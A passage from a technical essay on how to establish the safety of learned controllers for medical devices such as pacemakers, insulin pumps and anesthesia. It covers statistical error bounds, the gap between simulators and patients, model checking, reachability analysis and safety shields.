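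Dietrich and colleagues could not use the usual formulas for counting failures because their runs carry different weights, so they derived a bound that depends on how much the weighted results vary. They drew 15% of the runs from the region where they expected failures and the rest from the original distribution, which kept every weight below 1.18. When *N* runs produce no failures, their bound is about 10 ÷ *N* at 95% confidence, compared with 3 ÷ *N* from the rule of three for the same number of ordinary runs. Their general method is therefore worse than ordinary sampling for an error-free test, although it is better once failures appear.

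### Searching for a failure

Engineers looking for a fault don't have to sample at random. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. A search designed for one task may be poor at another.

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to find the most likely way to make a controller fail. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes how an earlier team used it on a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system to find the flight paths most likely to end in a collision.

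For a pacemaker, the opposing agent would control the heart. At each step it would choose whether a natural beat occurs, and the frozen pacemaker program would respond. The agent would earn a large reward if the program broke the specification and lose reward for each unlikely choice. If the loss is the negative logarithm of each choice's probability, the total loss depends on the probability of the whole sequence. The agent therefore learns to cause an error with the most probable rhythm it can find.

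One confirmed failure disproves a claim that the controller never makes errors, however many error-free steps came before it. Engineers can replay the sequence and check it against the specification to see exactly what went wrong. They can also calculate how often the original simulation would produce that sequence. If it would occur once in 10 million cycles, the controller makes at least one error every 116 days on average at 60 beats per minute. The true rate could be much higher, because other sequences may also cause errors.

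Delecki and colleagues warn that searches of this kind, including adaptive stress testing, tend to converge on a single failure. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) describes a search for many different failures. It tries scenarios on a substitute system that is easier to run, learns where the substitute's failures are misleading and uses this to choose tests for the target system. In driving, robot manipulation and four-legged walking, it found up to twice as many failures as the best competing method for the same number of target tests. To test a pacemaker, engineers could use a coarse heart model to choose which rhythms to test on a slower, more detailed one.

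A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. The opposing agent doesn't produce each rhythm at the rate patients would experience it, so engineers can't convert 100,000 failed attacks into error-free hours or apply the rule of three to them. The controller may be perfect, or the agent may have used all its attempts on one kind of rhythm that the controller handles correctly.

Searching only where the task looks hardest has a similar weakness. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), which studies almost flawless agents, questions whether testing only the most difficult tasks is enough. Its method prioritizes those tasks but still spreads tests across the rest. It also relies on failures clustering, so that a passed test makes nearby failures less likely. That may hold for a pacemaker program that mishandles a range of beat timings, but not for one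 that fails at a single tick.

Engineers can get a probability from an unsuccessful search if they know how often the search finds faults. They could estimate this by planting faults in copies of the controller and counting how many the search finds. Suppose it finds 90% of them, and real faults are equally easy to find. The search would then miss a faulty controller 10% of the time, and this 10% replaces (1 − *p*)ⁿ in the formula for perfection. An unsuccessful search would raise the chance of perfection from *q* = 0.5 to 91%. However, real faults may not be as easy to find as planted ones, because engineers can only plant the kinds of fault they have thought of.

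## Do results on simulated disease carry over to patients?

A longer run, a better prior or a cleverer search can each improve the estimate of how often a controller errs in the simulator. None of them makes the simulator more like a patient. The difference between the two, the model gap, limits what any simulated test can show:

error rate in patients ≤ error rate in simulation + allowance for the model gap

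To put a number on the allowance, imagine attaching the same frozen controller to a simulated heart and a real one for a day. The allowance, δ, is the largest difference between the two hearts in the probability of any event that day, including a controller error. After *T* error-free simulated days, the upper bound on the share of patient days with an error is about

3 ÷ *T* + δ

More simulated steps shrink only the first term. For example, δ is 1% if the simulation is accurate except on one day in 100, when the patient's heart does something the simulated heart never does and the controller always errs.

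| Error-free simulated time | Bound from the run | Allowance for the model gap | Bound in patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10% of days | 1% | 11% |
| 30 years | 0.027% | 1% | 1.027% |
| 30,000 years | 0.00003% | 1% | 1.00003% |

At a million steps a second, extending the simulation from 30 years to 30,000 raises the computing time from one night to about a year and lowers the bound from 3.75 to 3.65 days with an error per year.

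Researchers need recordings from patients, not just simulator runs, to measure δ. If they checked 300 randomly chosen patient days and the simulator could produce everything in them, the rule of three would imply, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of patient days contain something it can't produce. Matching the 30-year run would take about 11,000 patient days, which 11,000 patients could supply in one day. If the simulator produces the right situations but at the wrong frequencies, engineers can correct for that with importance-sampling weights.

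Recordings show how a heart behaved with the device the patient already had, and the heart may respond differently to a new one.

### What the simulated hearts leave out

Komp gives the most detail about the simulated heart in his single-chamber study. That heart is an event scheduler. After each natural beat or pace, it sets a time for the next natural beat, counts ticks until then and reports a beat. A pace only resets the schedule. For the dual-chamber study, Komp lists the disease states and says that the heart's rate drifted, but he gives no comparable algorithm.

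In a scheduler of this kind, every pace makes the heart contract, but a patient's pacing lead can break or shift, and the heart may then fail to respond.

The dual-chamber simulation also reported every natural beat without sensing errors. This omission matters most for patients who depend on their device. If a patient has complete heart block and the pacemaker mistakes a chest-muscle signal for a ventricular beat, it withholds the next pace, and the ventricles may not contract at all. A checker that receives the same inputs as the controller would count no error, because the rules require the controller to wait after a valid beat.

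The agents had trained on the irregular heart, so their test on it is weak evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar hearts. The other five states have different rhythms, but all six lack whatever the simulator omits.

An important example is backward conduction, in which a signal travels from the ventricles to the atria. In some patients, this can lead a dual-chamber pacemaker to cause a fast rhythm called pacemaker-mediated tachycardia. It often starts when an early ventricular beat sends a signal backward and makes the atria contract. The device senses this as a normal atrial beat, waits for the AV interval and paces the ventricle. That pace sends another signal backward, and the loop repeats.

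If the backward trip takes 300 milliseconds and the AV interval is 200, each loop lasts 500 milliseconds, so the heart beats 120 times a minute even if the patient is sitting still. Yet each pace follows the basic rules: an atrial beat comes first, no natural ventricular beat arrives in time, and the rate is within an upper limit of 120.

Under Komp's formal rules, the device extends the atrial refractory period after an early ventricular beat so that it ignores the echo, a signal conducted backward from the ventricles to the atria. But none of the six disease states, as he describes them, includes backward conduction. If the simulation never produces an echo, the test can't show whether the learned controller would handle one.

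More detailed heart models can reproduce the loop. In the early 2010s, Zhihao Jiang and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania built one whose conduction paths carry signals in both directions. Such a model runs more slowly than a scheduler, but one simulated minute could reveal a fault that would not appear in 30,000 simulated years on the scheduler.

### Zero errors under the wrong rules

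Both the simulated heart and the checker can be wrong. A count of zero errors means that the controller agreed with the specification, so the count doesn't include mistakes in the specification itself.

The refractory timer that failed to restart in Komp's dual-chamber model is a real example. He translated the rules by hand from ordinary language into 20 formulas. One combined model would have had too many states, so he converted the formulas into separate small models and ran them in order. Complete verification was beyond the scope of his thesis, so he tried two demanding scenarios of about 100 ticks each, and one exposed the mistake. Dole and colleagues had also validated their version of the rules on two scenarios.

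Suppose the refractory period is 350 milliseconds and an early beat arrives 300 milliseconds after a pace. The device should ignore further ventricular signals until 650 milliseconds after the pace, but with the mistake it starts accepting them at 350 milliseconds. If noise arrives at 500 milliseconds, the faulty model treats it as a valid beat and cancels a pace that the patient may need.

The recordings from which the agents learned probably came from this model too. Komp writes that they came from a pacemaker model "created and tested in Chapter 8" of his thesis, and that chapter takes its pacemaker from the specification in chapter 6, where he found the mistake. He doesn't say whether he repaired the model before it produced the recordings.

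If he left the mistake in, the agents may have learned it. His diagram of the learned rule would not reveal this, because it shows only whether each timer is running, not when it last restarted.

It would help if heart-rhythm specialists independently graded a random sample of simulated cycles without seeing the formal rules. If they agreed with the checker on all of 300 cycles, the checker would be wrong in at most 1% of cycles, at 95% confidence. That limit is nearly 30 times as high as the pacemaker run's own bound of one faulty cycle in 2,857. The specialists would have to grade all 8,571 cycles to match that bound.

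### A glucose controller that failed once in 12 years

Glucose control offers more evidence, because researchers have tested learned controllers on a detailed simulator of type 1 diabetes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to set the insulin dose every five minutes from the past four hours of glucose and insulin data. The networks received no advance information about meals. For testing, the researchers froze each network and removed the randomness from its choices.

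The researchers used 30 virtual patients: ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. They trained each patient's controller three times from different random starts and tested every version in 100 ten-day runs. This gave 9,000 runs, or 246 simulated years, for each training method. They counted a run as a catastrophic failure if glucose fell below 5 mg/dL; the normal range is roughly 70 to 180.

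One method took a network trained on one patient and adjusted it to another. These controllers had 20 catastrophic failures in the full test, but none in the runs that used the first five random seeds, which set the meals and sensor noise.

| Test | Runs | Simulated time | Catastrophic failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First five seeds, ten-day runs | 450 | 12 years | 0 |
| Three-day runs | 9,000 | 74 years | 5 |
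| All seeds, ten-day runs | 9,000 | 246 years | 20 |

The 12 years without a failure contain about 1.3 million steps, nearly four times as many as the pacemaker test. The controllers failed once in 4,500 days on average, so a test of that length, split into 450 ten-day runs, had about a 37% chance of showing no failure. For 450 runs without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.67% of runs failing, which is consistent with the 0.22% found in the full test.

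Short and long runs have similar failure rates per day, with one failure in 5,400 days for the short runs and one in 4,500 for the long ones. With so few failures, the difference could easily be due to chance. Fox and colleagues suggest that longer runs have a higher failure rate. That is true per run, but a ten-day run has more time in which to fail.

Failures were also uneven across patients. One virtual adult had the highest failure rate in experiment after experiment, so an average over all 30 patients understates the risk to similar people.

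The choice of which version of each network to test made a much larger difference. Performance rose and fell during training, and the last version was often bad. When Fox and colleagues tested the final versions of the networks they had trained from scratch, 44.56% of runs ended in catastrophic failure. Choosing the version with the lowest average risk in a separate ten-day trial reduced this to 19.39%. When they first excluded every version that had let glucose fall below 30 mg/dL in that trial, the rate dropped to 0.07%. Researchers who report an error-free run therefore need to explain how they chose the controller.

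Fox and colleagues then kept only the best of the three random starts for each patient, again judged on separate data. The failure rate of the networks trained from scratch fell from 0.07% to zero. But this left only 3,000 runs, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%, which doesn't rule out the old rate. If the true rate were still 0.07%, a test of that size would show no failures about 12% of the time.

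Training on a simulated patient can introduce failures. The transferred networks had no failures before Fox and colleagues adjusted them to new patients. After five rounds of adjustment the failure rate was 0.5%, and it later settled at 0.22%. The researchers think the networks may have learned to give insulin too aggressively.

### How well does the diabetes simulator match patients?

All of those failures occurred in one simulator, from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova. It tracks 13 quantities as glucose enters the blood from the gut and liver and insulin removes it. US regulators accept it as a substitute for animal trials. In 2014, its developers reported that it matched glucose traces from a clinical trial.

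A comparison in Fox and colleagues' paper gives a rough idea of the model gap. They simulated an idealized version of manual treatment, in which the patient counts carbohydrates correctly and takes the recommended dose. Glucose stayed in the normal range 71% of the time. In an earlier study of real people managing their own diabetes, the figure was 52%. Part of the 19-point difference arises because real people misjudge meals and forget doses, rather than from errors in the simulator. Still, anyone who used the simulation to predict the results of ordinary treatment would have been far too optimistic.

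The simulator can also overstate the risk. Its virtual patients never eat in response to low glucose, whereas real people usually do when they notice the symptoms. Real patients might have prevented some of the 20 catastrophic failures by drinking juice.

A simulator's match with clinical traces is weakest as evidence at dangerous glucose levels, where accuracy matters most for safety. Researchers would not let a volunteer's glucose fall to 5 mg/dL in a trial, so nobody has data to check the simulator at that level. The simulator may predict an average afternoon well and still be wrong about how often, or how quickly, a patient reaches a dangerous level.

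Fox and colleagues add that the simulator may not capture how a patient's body changes over time, and that its virtual patients don't differ by sex or ethnicity. They also found a mistake in their own software, which had estimated the wrong age for many patients. The mistake changed the patients' estimated energy needs, and therefore their simulated meals, by up to 10%. The effect was small, but running the same software for longer would not have revealed the mistake.

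### When a proof meets a second simulator

Testing one controller on two different simulators shows the gap more directly. In *Glycemic Safety Tube*, Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026) designed a glucose controller by hand, with no learning, and proved that it would keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL in a model with only three quantities: glucose, insulin in the blood and the delayed effect of that insulin. The proof covers every patient whose characteristics stay within set ranges, provided meals are not too large and the controller's settings meet certain conditions.

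Singh and colleagues then ran 300 three-day simulations on the three-quantity model, varying the patients, the meals or both. Glucose stayed in range throughout every run. Even without the proof, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 1% on the share of runs that leave the range.

The same controller was then tested, without retuning, on a version of the 13-quantity diabetes simulator, with six virtual patients who each ate three meals a day. All six had glucose above 180 mg/dL for between 1.25% and 10.42% of the time. The average was 6.60%, or about 95 minutes a day. Even without meals, three of the six went slightly above the limit.

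If those six patients were a random sample, we can be 95% confident that at least 61% of such patients would leave the range. So with the same controller, at most 1% of runs went out of range on the simple model, compared with at least 61% of patients on the detailed one. More runs on the simple model would only have lowered the 1% bound.

The proof is still valid, because it applies only to the simple model. In that model, insulin enters the blood directly, but a real pump delivers it under the skin, where it takes time to absorb. Glucose sensors add a further delay. Singh and colleagues plan to include both delays in later work and describe extending the proof to the 13-quantity model as an open problem.

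The controller still did well by clinical standards, keeping glucose in range 93.4% of the time against a usual target of 70%. None of the six patients had glucose below 70 mg/dL, which is a more urgent danger than high glucose. But with only six patients, this rules out only rates above about 39%, so it doesn't show that low glucose would be rare.

Testing the controller in a second simulator is an easy way to look for a gap between the model and real patients. Different results mean that at least one simulator is wrong about patients, but matching results don't rule out a gap, because both simulators may omit the same thing.

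### From a simulated patient to volunteers

Few learned controllers have faced the hardest test, which is moving from simulation to people. In *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014) trained a program to control the flow of propofol, a drug that makes patients unconscious. Every five seconds, the program chose one of 15 flow rates to hold the bispectral index, a score calculated from brain activity, at a target. The score runs from 0 (no activity) to 100 (fully awake).

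The program trained on one standard patient, a 21-year-old man weighing 75 kilograms, although the speed at which the drug reached his brain varied. Training took 50 million simulated sessions of 1,000 choices each. Moore and colleagues then froze the program, partly because it is easier to argue that a fixed policy is safe. They tested it for four hours on each of 1,000 virtual patients, who differed in age, weight and sensitivity to the drug. They also added measurement noise and sudden surgical stimuli, which had not been part of the training.

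After the program met the researchers' goals in simulation, they tried it on 15 healthy volunteers. Each spent about half an hour at a target of 40 and half an hour at 60. In the table, wobble measures how much the error varies within one person. The simulated figures are medians across patients, and the volunteers' figures are means.

| Measure | Goal | Simulated patients | Volunteers, target 60 | Volunteers, target 40 |
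|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median absolute error | 7.5% | 3.3% | 2.8% | 7.4% |
| Wobble | 5.0% | 3.3% | 2.6% | 6.2% |
| Root-mean-square error (points) | 5.0 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.5 |

The simulation predicted performance well at the lighter target, but at the deeper one the actual error was more than twice the simulated error. Part of the increase comes from expressing the error as a percentage, since three points is a larger percentage of 40 than of 60, but the error in points also rose. Moore and colleagues suspect that at deep levels, propofol stored in the body's tissues keeps entering the blood after the pump stops, making it harder for the program to judge the effect of its actions.

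The true difference may be larger. The paper also lists results for each volunteer, and at the deeper target their median absolute errors average 9.5%, not 7.4%, which would miss the goal of 7.5%. Leaving out a volunteer who had a cold and coughed heavily lowers the average only to 9%. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Two problems appeared only in people. One was that volunteers' brain scores sometimes swung above and below the target in pilot studies. Moore and colleagues blamed their noise filter, which added to the roughly two-and-a-half-minute delay before the drug takes effect, so the program kept reacting too late. They replaced the heavy filtering with a gentler method before the main study.

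The second problem was sleep. When eight volunteers went from the deeper target to the lighter one, the program stopped the drug to let them become more alert. In five, the brain score stayed low. One volunteer's score was still near 40 after ten minutes without propofol, although the drug model predicted that the volunteer would be almost awake. The clinicians concluded that the five had fallen asleep, and woke them by speaking to them or shaking a shoulder.

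Five of the eight volunteers fell asleep, which the simulated patients could not do. The 4,000 hours of simulated testing therefore could not have revealed this event, which appeared in about 15 hours of testing with volunteers. Sleep would be less likely during real surgery, with its noise and pain, so the volunteers were not a perfect model of patients either.

At the deeper target, most volunteers in the study were markedly more or less sensitive to propofol than the drug model predicted. The program still kept them reasonably close to the target by repeatedly measuring the result and adjusting the dose. A controller with good feedback can tolerate many errors in the model it trained on, so the true error rate in patients may be well below the bound that includes δ.

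### Using records from real patients

A small trial in people can reveal unexpected effects, such as those of sleep, but it can't show that serious errors are rare. Suppose 15 adults each used a learned insulin controller for one 20-hour session and nobody had a serious adverse event. With 95% confidence, this would rule out only event rates above 18% per session. The 300 hours would include 3,600 five-minute steps, about 1% of the number in the pacemaker test.

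If the learned controller is a copy of an existing one, engineers can test it on many more hours of recordings, taken from patients who had the original device. They feed the recorded inputs to the frozen copy and compare its choices with the original's. As long as the two agree at every step, the patient would have responded to the copy in exactly the same way, so the recording remains valid and the test needs no simulated patient.

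The same test could be used on Komp and colleagues' agents, since they learned to imitate a rule-based pacemaker. About 11,000 randomly chosen patient days without a disagreement would support an upper limit of one disagreement every ten years, with no need to allow for differences between a simulated heart and a real one. The recordings would have to include everything the controller senses, at the full speed of its clock, and come from the kinds of patients who will receive the new device.

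The comparison can show only that the copy behaves like the original, including any mistakes the original makes. A controller meant to improve on the old device, such as one that matches the natural rhythm in Mobitz II block, must sometimes act differently. Once it does, the recording no longer shows how the patient would have responded, so engineers again need a simulation or a trial.

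## Can the controller be checked completely instead of sampled?

A frozen controller responds to the same input with the same action, or at least with the same probabilities. If it has few possible inputs, engineers can test every one instead of waiting for each to appear in a simulated heart or a patient recording. They then know how the controller responds to every input, so the result needs no confidence level. This is realistic for a basic pacemaker but much harder for an insulin controller. When engineers can't check the controller completely, they can use a smaller, checkable program to enforce safety.

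### The state machine drawn from the test

Komp and colleagues used their diagram of the learned rule as a second check. The diagram, a state machine, shows the agent's action in each state, and it was the same for all eight agents. A pacemaker designer inspected it by eye and found it correct.

The name of each state is a code of eight binary digits.

| Digit, from the left | Meaning |
|---|---|
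| 1 | Which interval the device is in (1 for VA, 0 for AV) |
| 2 | The ventricle has just beaten |
| 3 | The atrium has just beaten |
| 4 | The interval is still running |
| 5 | Atrial refractory period is running |
| 6 | Atrial blanking period is running |
| 7 | Ventricular refractory period is running |
| 8 | Ventricular blanking period is running |

In state 10011111, for example, the VA interval has just begun and all four blanking and refractory periods are running.

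The diagram in Komp's thesis has 20 states, 13 in the VA interval and seven in the AV interval. In six of these states, three in each interval, the interval has run out. The diagram also has three arrows for atrial paces and three for ventricular paces. The whole learned rule therefore seems to be to wait while the interval is running and pace the chamber that is due when it runs out. This rule depends only on the first and fourth digits.

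A diagram can reveal choices that an error count misses. In state 11000000, for example, the agent paces the atrium despite a ventricular beat in the same tick. The test counted this as correct, but a cardiologist could dispute it. Inspection by eye is also fallible. The thesis diagram labels state 10111010 as a ventricular beat, although its digits record an atrial one.

The main weakness is that the diagram contains only transitions that occurred in simulation. None of its 20 states has a beat in both chambers during the same tick. A tick lasts 28.6 milliseconds, so an early ventricular beat in a patient could easily fall in the same tick as an atrial one. Each tick in the recordings that trained the reward machines had one of five codes, so the simulation may have been unable to represent two beats at once.

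The inspection is therefore not independent of the error-free run, because both relied on the same simulated heart. Replacing an automatic checker with a human one is useful, but the designer could not inspect states that the simulation never produced, and would need an estimate such as Good-Turing to judge how much was missing.

### Would 256 questions be enough?

If the eight-digit binary code is everything the agent receives, engineers can feed all 256 combinations to the network and read its response to each. At a million queries a second, this takes about a quarter of a millisecond. It would cover the 236 combinations missing from the diagram, including the 64 with simultaneous beats. Some of the others should never occur. For example, Komp's rules have no ventricular refractory period during the AV interval, which excludes 64 combinations.

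The queries would also reveal rare random errors. The network calculates a probability for each action, so engineers could read off a 1-in-100,000 chance of a needless pace. To rule out an error rate that high by simulation, they would need about 300,000 error-free visits to that state.

However, neither the paper nor the thesis states what input the agent receives. Both define its policy as a rule that maps a state to action probabilities, without listing what the state contains. Komp writes that he collapsed the timers to single bits to name the states, which suggests that the simulator kept more detailed timer values, and the agent may have seen them. The diagram doesn't show whether it did, because an agent that read the full timers and paced when they ran out would produce the same 20 states.

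A complete check could still be practical if the agent's input includes the full timers. If each of the five timers can take 35 values, then together with the other three digits there are about 420 million inputs, which the network could process in seven minutes. Many of these inputs could never occur, but including them adds little time.

A controller with memory has far more possible inputs to check. Dole and colleagues gave their Mobitz II agent the last ten AV intervals so that it could follow the patient's rhythm. If each interval can take ten values, there are ten billion possible histories. Combining these with the 420 million inputs would extend the check from seven minutes to more than 130,000 years.

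Checking every response tests only the agent. If the agent receives only the eight digits, other software must count the ticks and decide which beats are valid. The refractory timer that failed to restart in Komp's model belongs to that software, so the device could cancel a pace the patient needs even if all 256 responses are correct.

### Checking the controller and the heart together

A list of responses also can't show what happens when the controller and the heart keep reacting to each other. In pacemaker-mediated tachycardia, each pace follows the basic rules, but the heart still beats too fast. Engineers can look for this kind of feedback loop with a model checker, a program that explores every state a combined system can reach.

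The model checker begins with the starting state and adds every state that could come next. It repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. If any state breaks a rule, the checker can output the path that led there for engineers to replay. If no state breaks the rule, the rule holds for runs of any length in that model.

When the heart behaves randomly, the model checker can also calculate the probability of an error. Let *x*(*s*) be the probability of ever reaching an error from state *s*. It is 1 if *s* is itself an error and 0 if no error is reachable from *s*. For every other state,

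*x*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*s*, *s*′) × *x*(*s*′)

where *P*(*s*, *s*′) is the probability of moving from *s* to *s*′ in one step. This gives one equation per state, and solving them all together gives the exact probability for the model.

Komp applied this method to all five versions of his single-chamber pacemaker, including the one whose agent never learned the task. The model checker calculated the highest probability with which any controller could satisfy the rules.

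| Ticks per interval | States of the combined system | Best possible score | Learned controller's score | Training episodes | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 120 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100,000 | 3.8 s |
| 8 | 270 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100,000 | 3.1 s |
| 10 | 884 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 250,000 | 6.7 s |
| 14 | 2,882 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5 million | 171 s |
| 16 | 4,360 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 10 million | 8.9 s |

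The best possible score in the last row shows that a correct controller existed, but the agent failed to learn it. The ten million training episodes in that row took less than a microsecond each, compared with 34 microseconds in the row above. The agent may therefore have made a mistake almost immediately in nearly every episode and never got far enough to learn the rest of the cycle.

A score of zero doesn't measure how often the controller errs. If the rules must hold forever and an error is possible in every cycle, the controller will eventually make one, so it scores zero even if the first error takes ten years on average. Engineers who want an error rate have to compute it separately with the model checker.

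The comparison can also show that a good controller is imperfect. Komp trained other agents on a puzzle in which a character must cross slippery ice without falling into a trap. On one five-by-five grid, the best strategy always reached the goal, but the learned one succeeded with a probability of 0.939, so it would fail about one attempt in 16.

Larger systems are hard to check completely because combining models multiplies their numbers of states. If each of Komp's 20 dual-chamber formulas became a ten-state model, the combined model could have up to 10²⁰ states, so he kept the formulas separate.

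### Pacemakers that researchers have verified

*Closed-loop Verification of Medical Devices with Model Abstraction and Refinement*, by Jiang, Pajic and colleagues, model-checks a dual-chamber pacemaker whose rules were written by hand. It describes both the pacemaker and the heart as timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. It checks that the pacemaker keeps the heart from beating too slowly and does not drive it too fast, for every combination of pacemaker settings.

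One series of heart models ranges from a detailed one to a very simple one that can produce every possible input to the pacemaker. The simplest model can do everything the others can, and more, so a safety rule that holds for it holds for all of them. It covers every rhythm, including unusual ones that a scheduler picking random beats can miss however long it runs.

The disadvantage is false alarms, because the simple heart model can also behave in ways no real heart could. When the model checker finds a violation, the researchers test whether a more detailed heart model could produce it. If it couldn't, or if the violation is realistic but could come from more than one heart condition, they repeat the check with the more detailed model. Jiang and colleagues made these judgments by hand. They used the method to study two forms of pacemaker-mediated tachycardia and the algorithms manufacturers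 use to stop them.

In *Quantitative Verification of Implantable Cardiac Pacemakers*, Chen, Diciolla and colleagues (2012) argued that a heart model that can beat at any moment is too unrealistic for checking some properties. They replaced it with differential equations fitted to recordings from real hearts, divided time into two-millisecond steps and connected the new heart model to the Pennsylvania group's pacemaker model. The main property they checked was that every one-minute window should contain between 60 and 100 beats.

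In their probabilistic test, Chen and colleagues let the heart switch between normal, slow and fast rhythms at regular intervals. They checked all 3⁹ = 19,683 possible sequences of rhythms over nine intervals. The probability of a normal rate throughout was 46% with the pacemaker and 17% without it. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the heart beat too fast on its own, which a pacemaker can't correct.

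This calculation took almost 17 hours for less than ten minutes of heartbeat. It covered every possible order of the rhythms, but the equations produced only one sequence of beats within each rhythm. Unlike Jiang and colleagues' simplest heart model, it therefore did not cover every possible beat timing.

Chen and colleagues also modelled missed beats, which the 2024 pacemaker test left out. When noise made the pacemaker miss half of the heart's beats, it was likely to drive a healthy heart too fast.

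### A learned sepsis policy, checked in every state

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies model checking to a learned policy for treating sepsis, using COOL-MC, a tool that connects a trained policy to a model checker. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

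The simulated patient is a model built from the records of about 17,000 people in intensive care. It has 717 states, nearly all of which group similar patient conditions, and 25 possible treatments that combine five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor. The model has 112,821 transitions when every treatment is available in every state, and 35,045 once the policy fixes one treatment per state.

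This reduction is the main reason to check a learned policy instead of calculating the best one directly. In a small model, the model checker can find the best policy, so learning adds little. A larger model may be too large for this, but the part that a single policy can reach may still be small enough to check.

In the sepsis model that Gross checked, the best possible policy gives a survival probability of 87.51% and the worst gives 63.3%. The learned policy reached the maximum, but this is less impressive because its training began with copying the optimal policy that the model checker had found. Sampling would take about 420,000 simulated patients to estimate the learned policy's survival probability to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence, and no number of simulated patients could prove that a better policy doesn't exist.

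Gross also checked how patients reach each outcome. Under this policy, about 21.6% of patients survive without ever receiving treatment, more than half receive the maximum fluid dose at some point, and roughly 10% receive the maximum of both treatments.

Gross also removed the policy's inputs one at a time, recalculated survival, and found a weakness that the perfect score had not revealed. The policy depended mostly on how much fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. A separate method ranked this input as the most important in 93.4% of states. The policy may therefore have learned to adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. That works in this model but could fail for patients whose earlier doctors had different habits.

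COOL-MC uses only the policy's choice in each of the 717 states. It doesn't analyse the weights, so the size of the neural network, four layers of 512 neurons, hardly affects the check. Each state represents a group of patients by their average on each of 47 measurements. A real patient will almost never match these averages exactly, and the check does not cover the values in between.

COOL-MC also requires a policy that acts only on the current state and chooses from a fixed list of actions. A policy that uses the patient's history would need that history added to the state, which makes the model larger.

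### When the inputs are continuous

The glucose controllers that Fox and colleagues trained read 96 numbers at each step. Even if each number could take only ten values, there would be 10⁹⁶ possible inputs, too many to try one by one.

Reachability analysis checks whole ranges of inputs instead of individual samples. In the method described in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang and Johnson, 2018), engineers first calculate a set that contains every output the network could produce for a range of inputs. They combine this set with the equations for the controlled system to find a set containing every state the system could reach next. If that second set never overlaps an unsafe region, the controller is safe from every starting point in the range.

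The calculated set is usually larger than the true one, so the method can fail to prove that a safe controller is safe. Suppose a patient's glucose is between 100 and 140 mg/dL. The controller gives one unit of insulin at 100 and three at 140, increasing steadily in between, and each unit lowers glucose by 20. Every patient then ends at 80. A simple range calculation treats the dose as independent of the glucose level. It combines the lowest glucose with the highest dose to get 40, and the highest glucose with the lowest dose to get 120. Because 40 is dangerously low, the proof fails, although no patient would go below 80.

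Engineers can narrow the result by splitting the starting range. If they divide it into four ranges of 10 mg/dL, the calculated result for each stays between 70 and 90, so no patient falls below 70. But each quantity split into four multiplies the number of cases to check by four, so splitting all 13 quantities in the diabetes simulator would produce about 67 million.

Large networks make the calculation harder still. In a common type of neuron, the output is zero until the input passes a threshold, then rises in a straight line. A network of 64 such neurons has up to 2⁶⁴ (about 18 quintillion) combinations of active and inactive neurons, each with its own formula for the output. Most methods avoid examining them all by accepting wider ranges.

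The algorithm in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) advances one control step at a time and keeps the number of pieces below a chosen limit. It can prove that the system stays safe until it reaches a target or completes a set number of steps. In *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023), Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan reduced the computation needed by building a larger system whose variables bound those of the original. A single simulation of the larger system can then bound every path of the original.

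A proof for a fixed number of steps may be too short for a device that runs for years. Engineers can extend it if every state reachable after some time lies inside the starting set. The proof then applies again from there, so the controller is safe for as long as the model remains accurate. Pacemakers suit this approach because their timers restart with each beat, whereas a proof for a glucose controller would have to track the ranges of possible states for hours.

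### Guarding a controller that nobody has fully checked

If the learned controller is too complex to verify, engineers can add a shield and verify that instead. Komp describes how to build one by treating control as a game between the device and its surroundings. For a pacemaker, the opponent is the heart, and its moves are the times at which it beats. The engineers start with all the states that break no rule and remove any in which the heart could force an error whatever the device does. They repeat this until there are no more states to remove. The shield then permits only actions that keep the device in the remaining states.

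A shield that only blocked paces would not help a patient in complete heart block if the controller never paced. Komp's design for Mobitz II block therefore keeps a conventional pacemaker running, which delivers the pace at its usual time if the agent does nothing. The agent can only pace the ventricle earlier than the pacemaker would, and the shield allows this only during the AV interval and within the rate limits. In the model, the worst the agent can do within these limits is cause an awkwardly timed beat.

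*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) applies a similar idea to insulin. The system has a neural controller, a simple backup and a switch that chooses between them. The backup turns the insulin pump off, since no controller can take back insulin it has already given. The researchers call a state recoverable if glucose will stay above 4 mmol/L (72 mg/dL) once the backup takes over.

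Let *R* be the set of recoverable states and *f*(*s*, *a*) the state that follows when the device takes action *a* in state *s*. The switch lets the neural controller act only if

*f*(*s*, *a*) is in *R*

Otherwise, the backup takes over and, by the definition of *R*, also keeps the patient in *R*. A patient who starts in *R* therefore never leaves it. The proof does not depend on the network's weights, so it still holds after retraining, unlike the result of an error-free test.

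Phan and colleagues used this freedom to retrain the neural controller while the backup was in control. They had deliberately undertrained it so that it would make mistakes. In 10,000 simulated runs, the switch intervened in 250 of the first 400 and in none after that. They then ran the original and retrained controllers from the same 1,000 random starting states. The original reached an unrecoverable state every time, and the retrained one never did.

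By the rule of three, zero failures in 1,000 runs gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share of runs in which the retrained controller would make an unrecoverable choice. With the switch in place, this limits how often the backup has to turn the pump off, rather than how often the controller endangers the patient.

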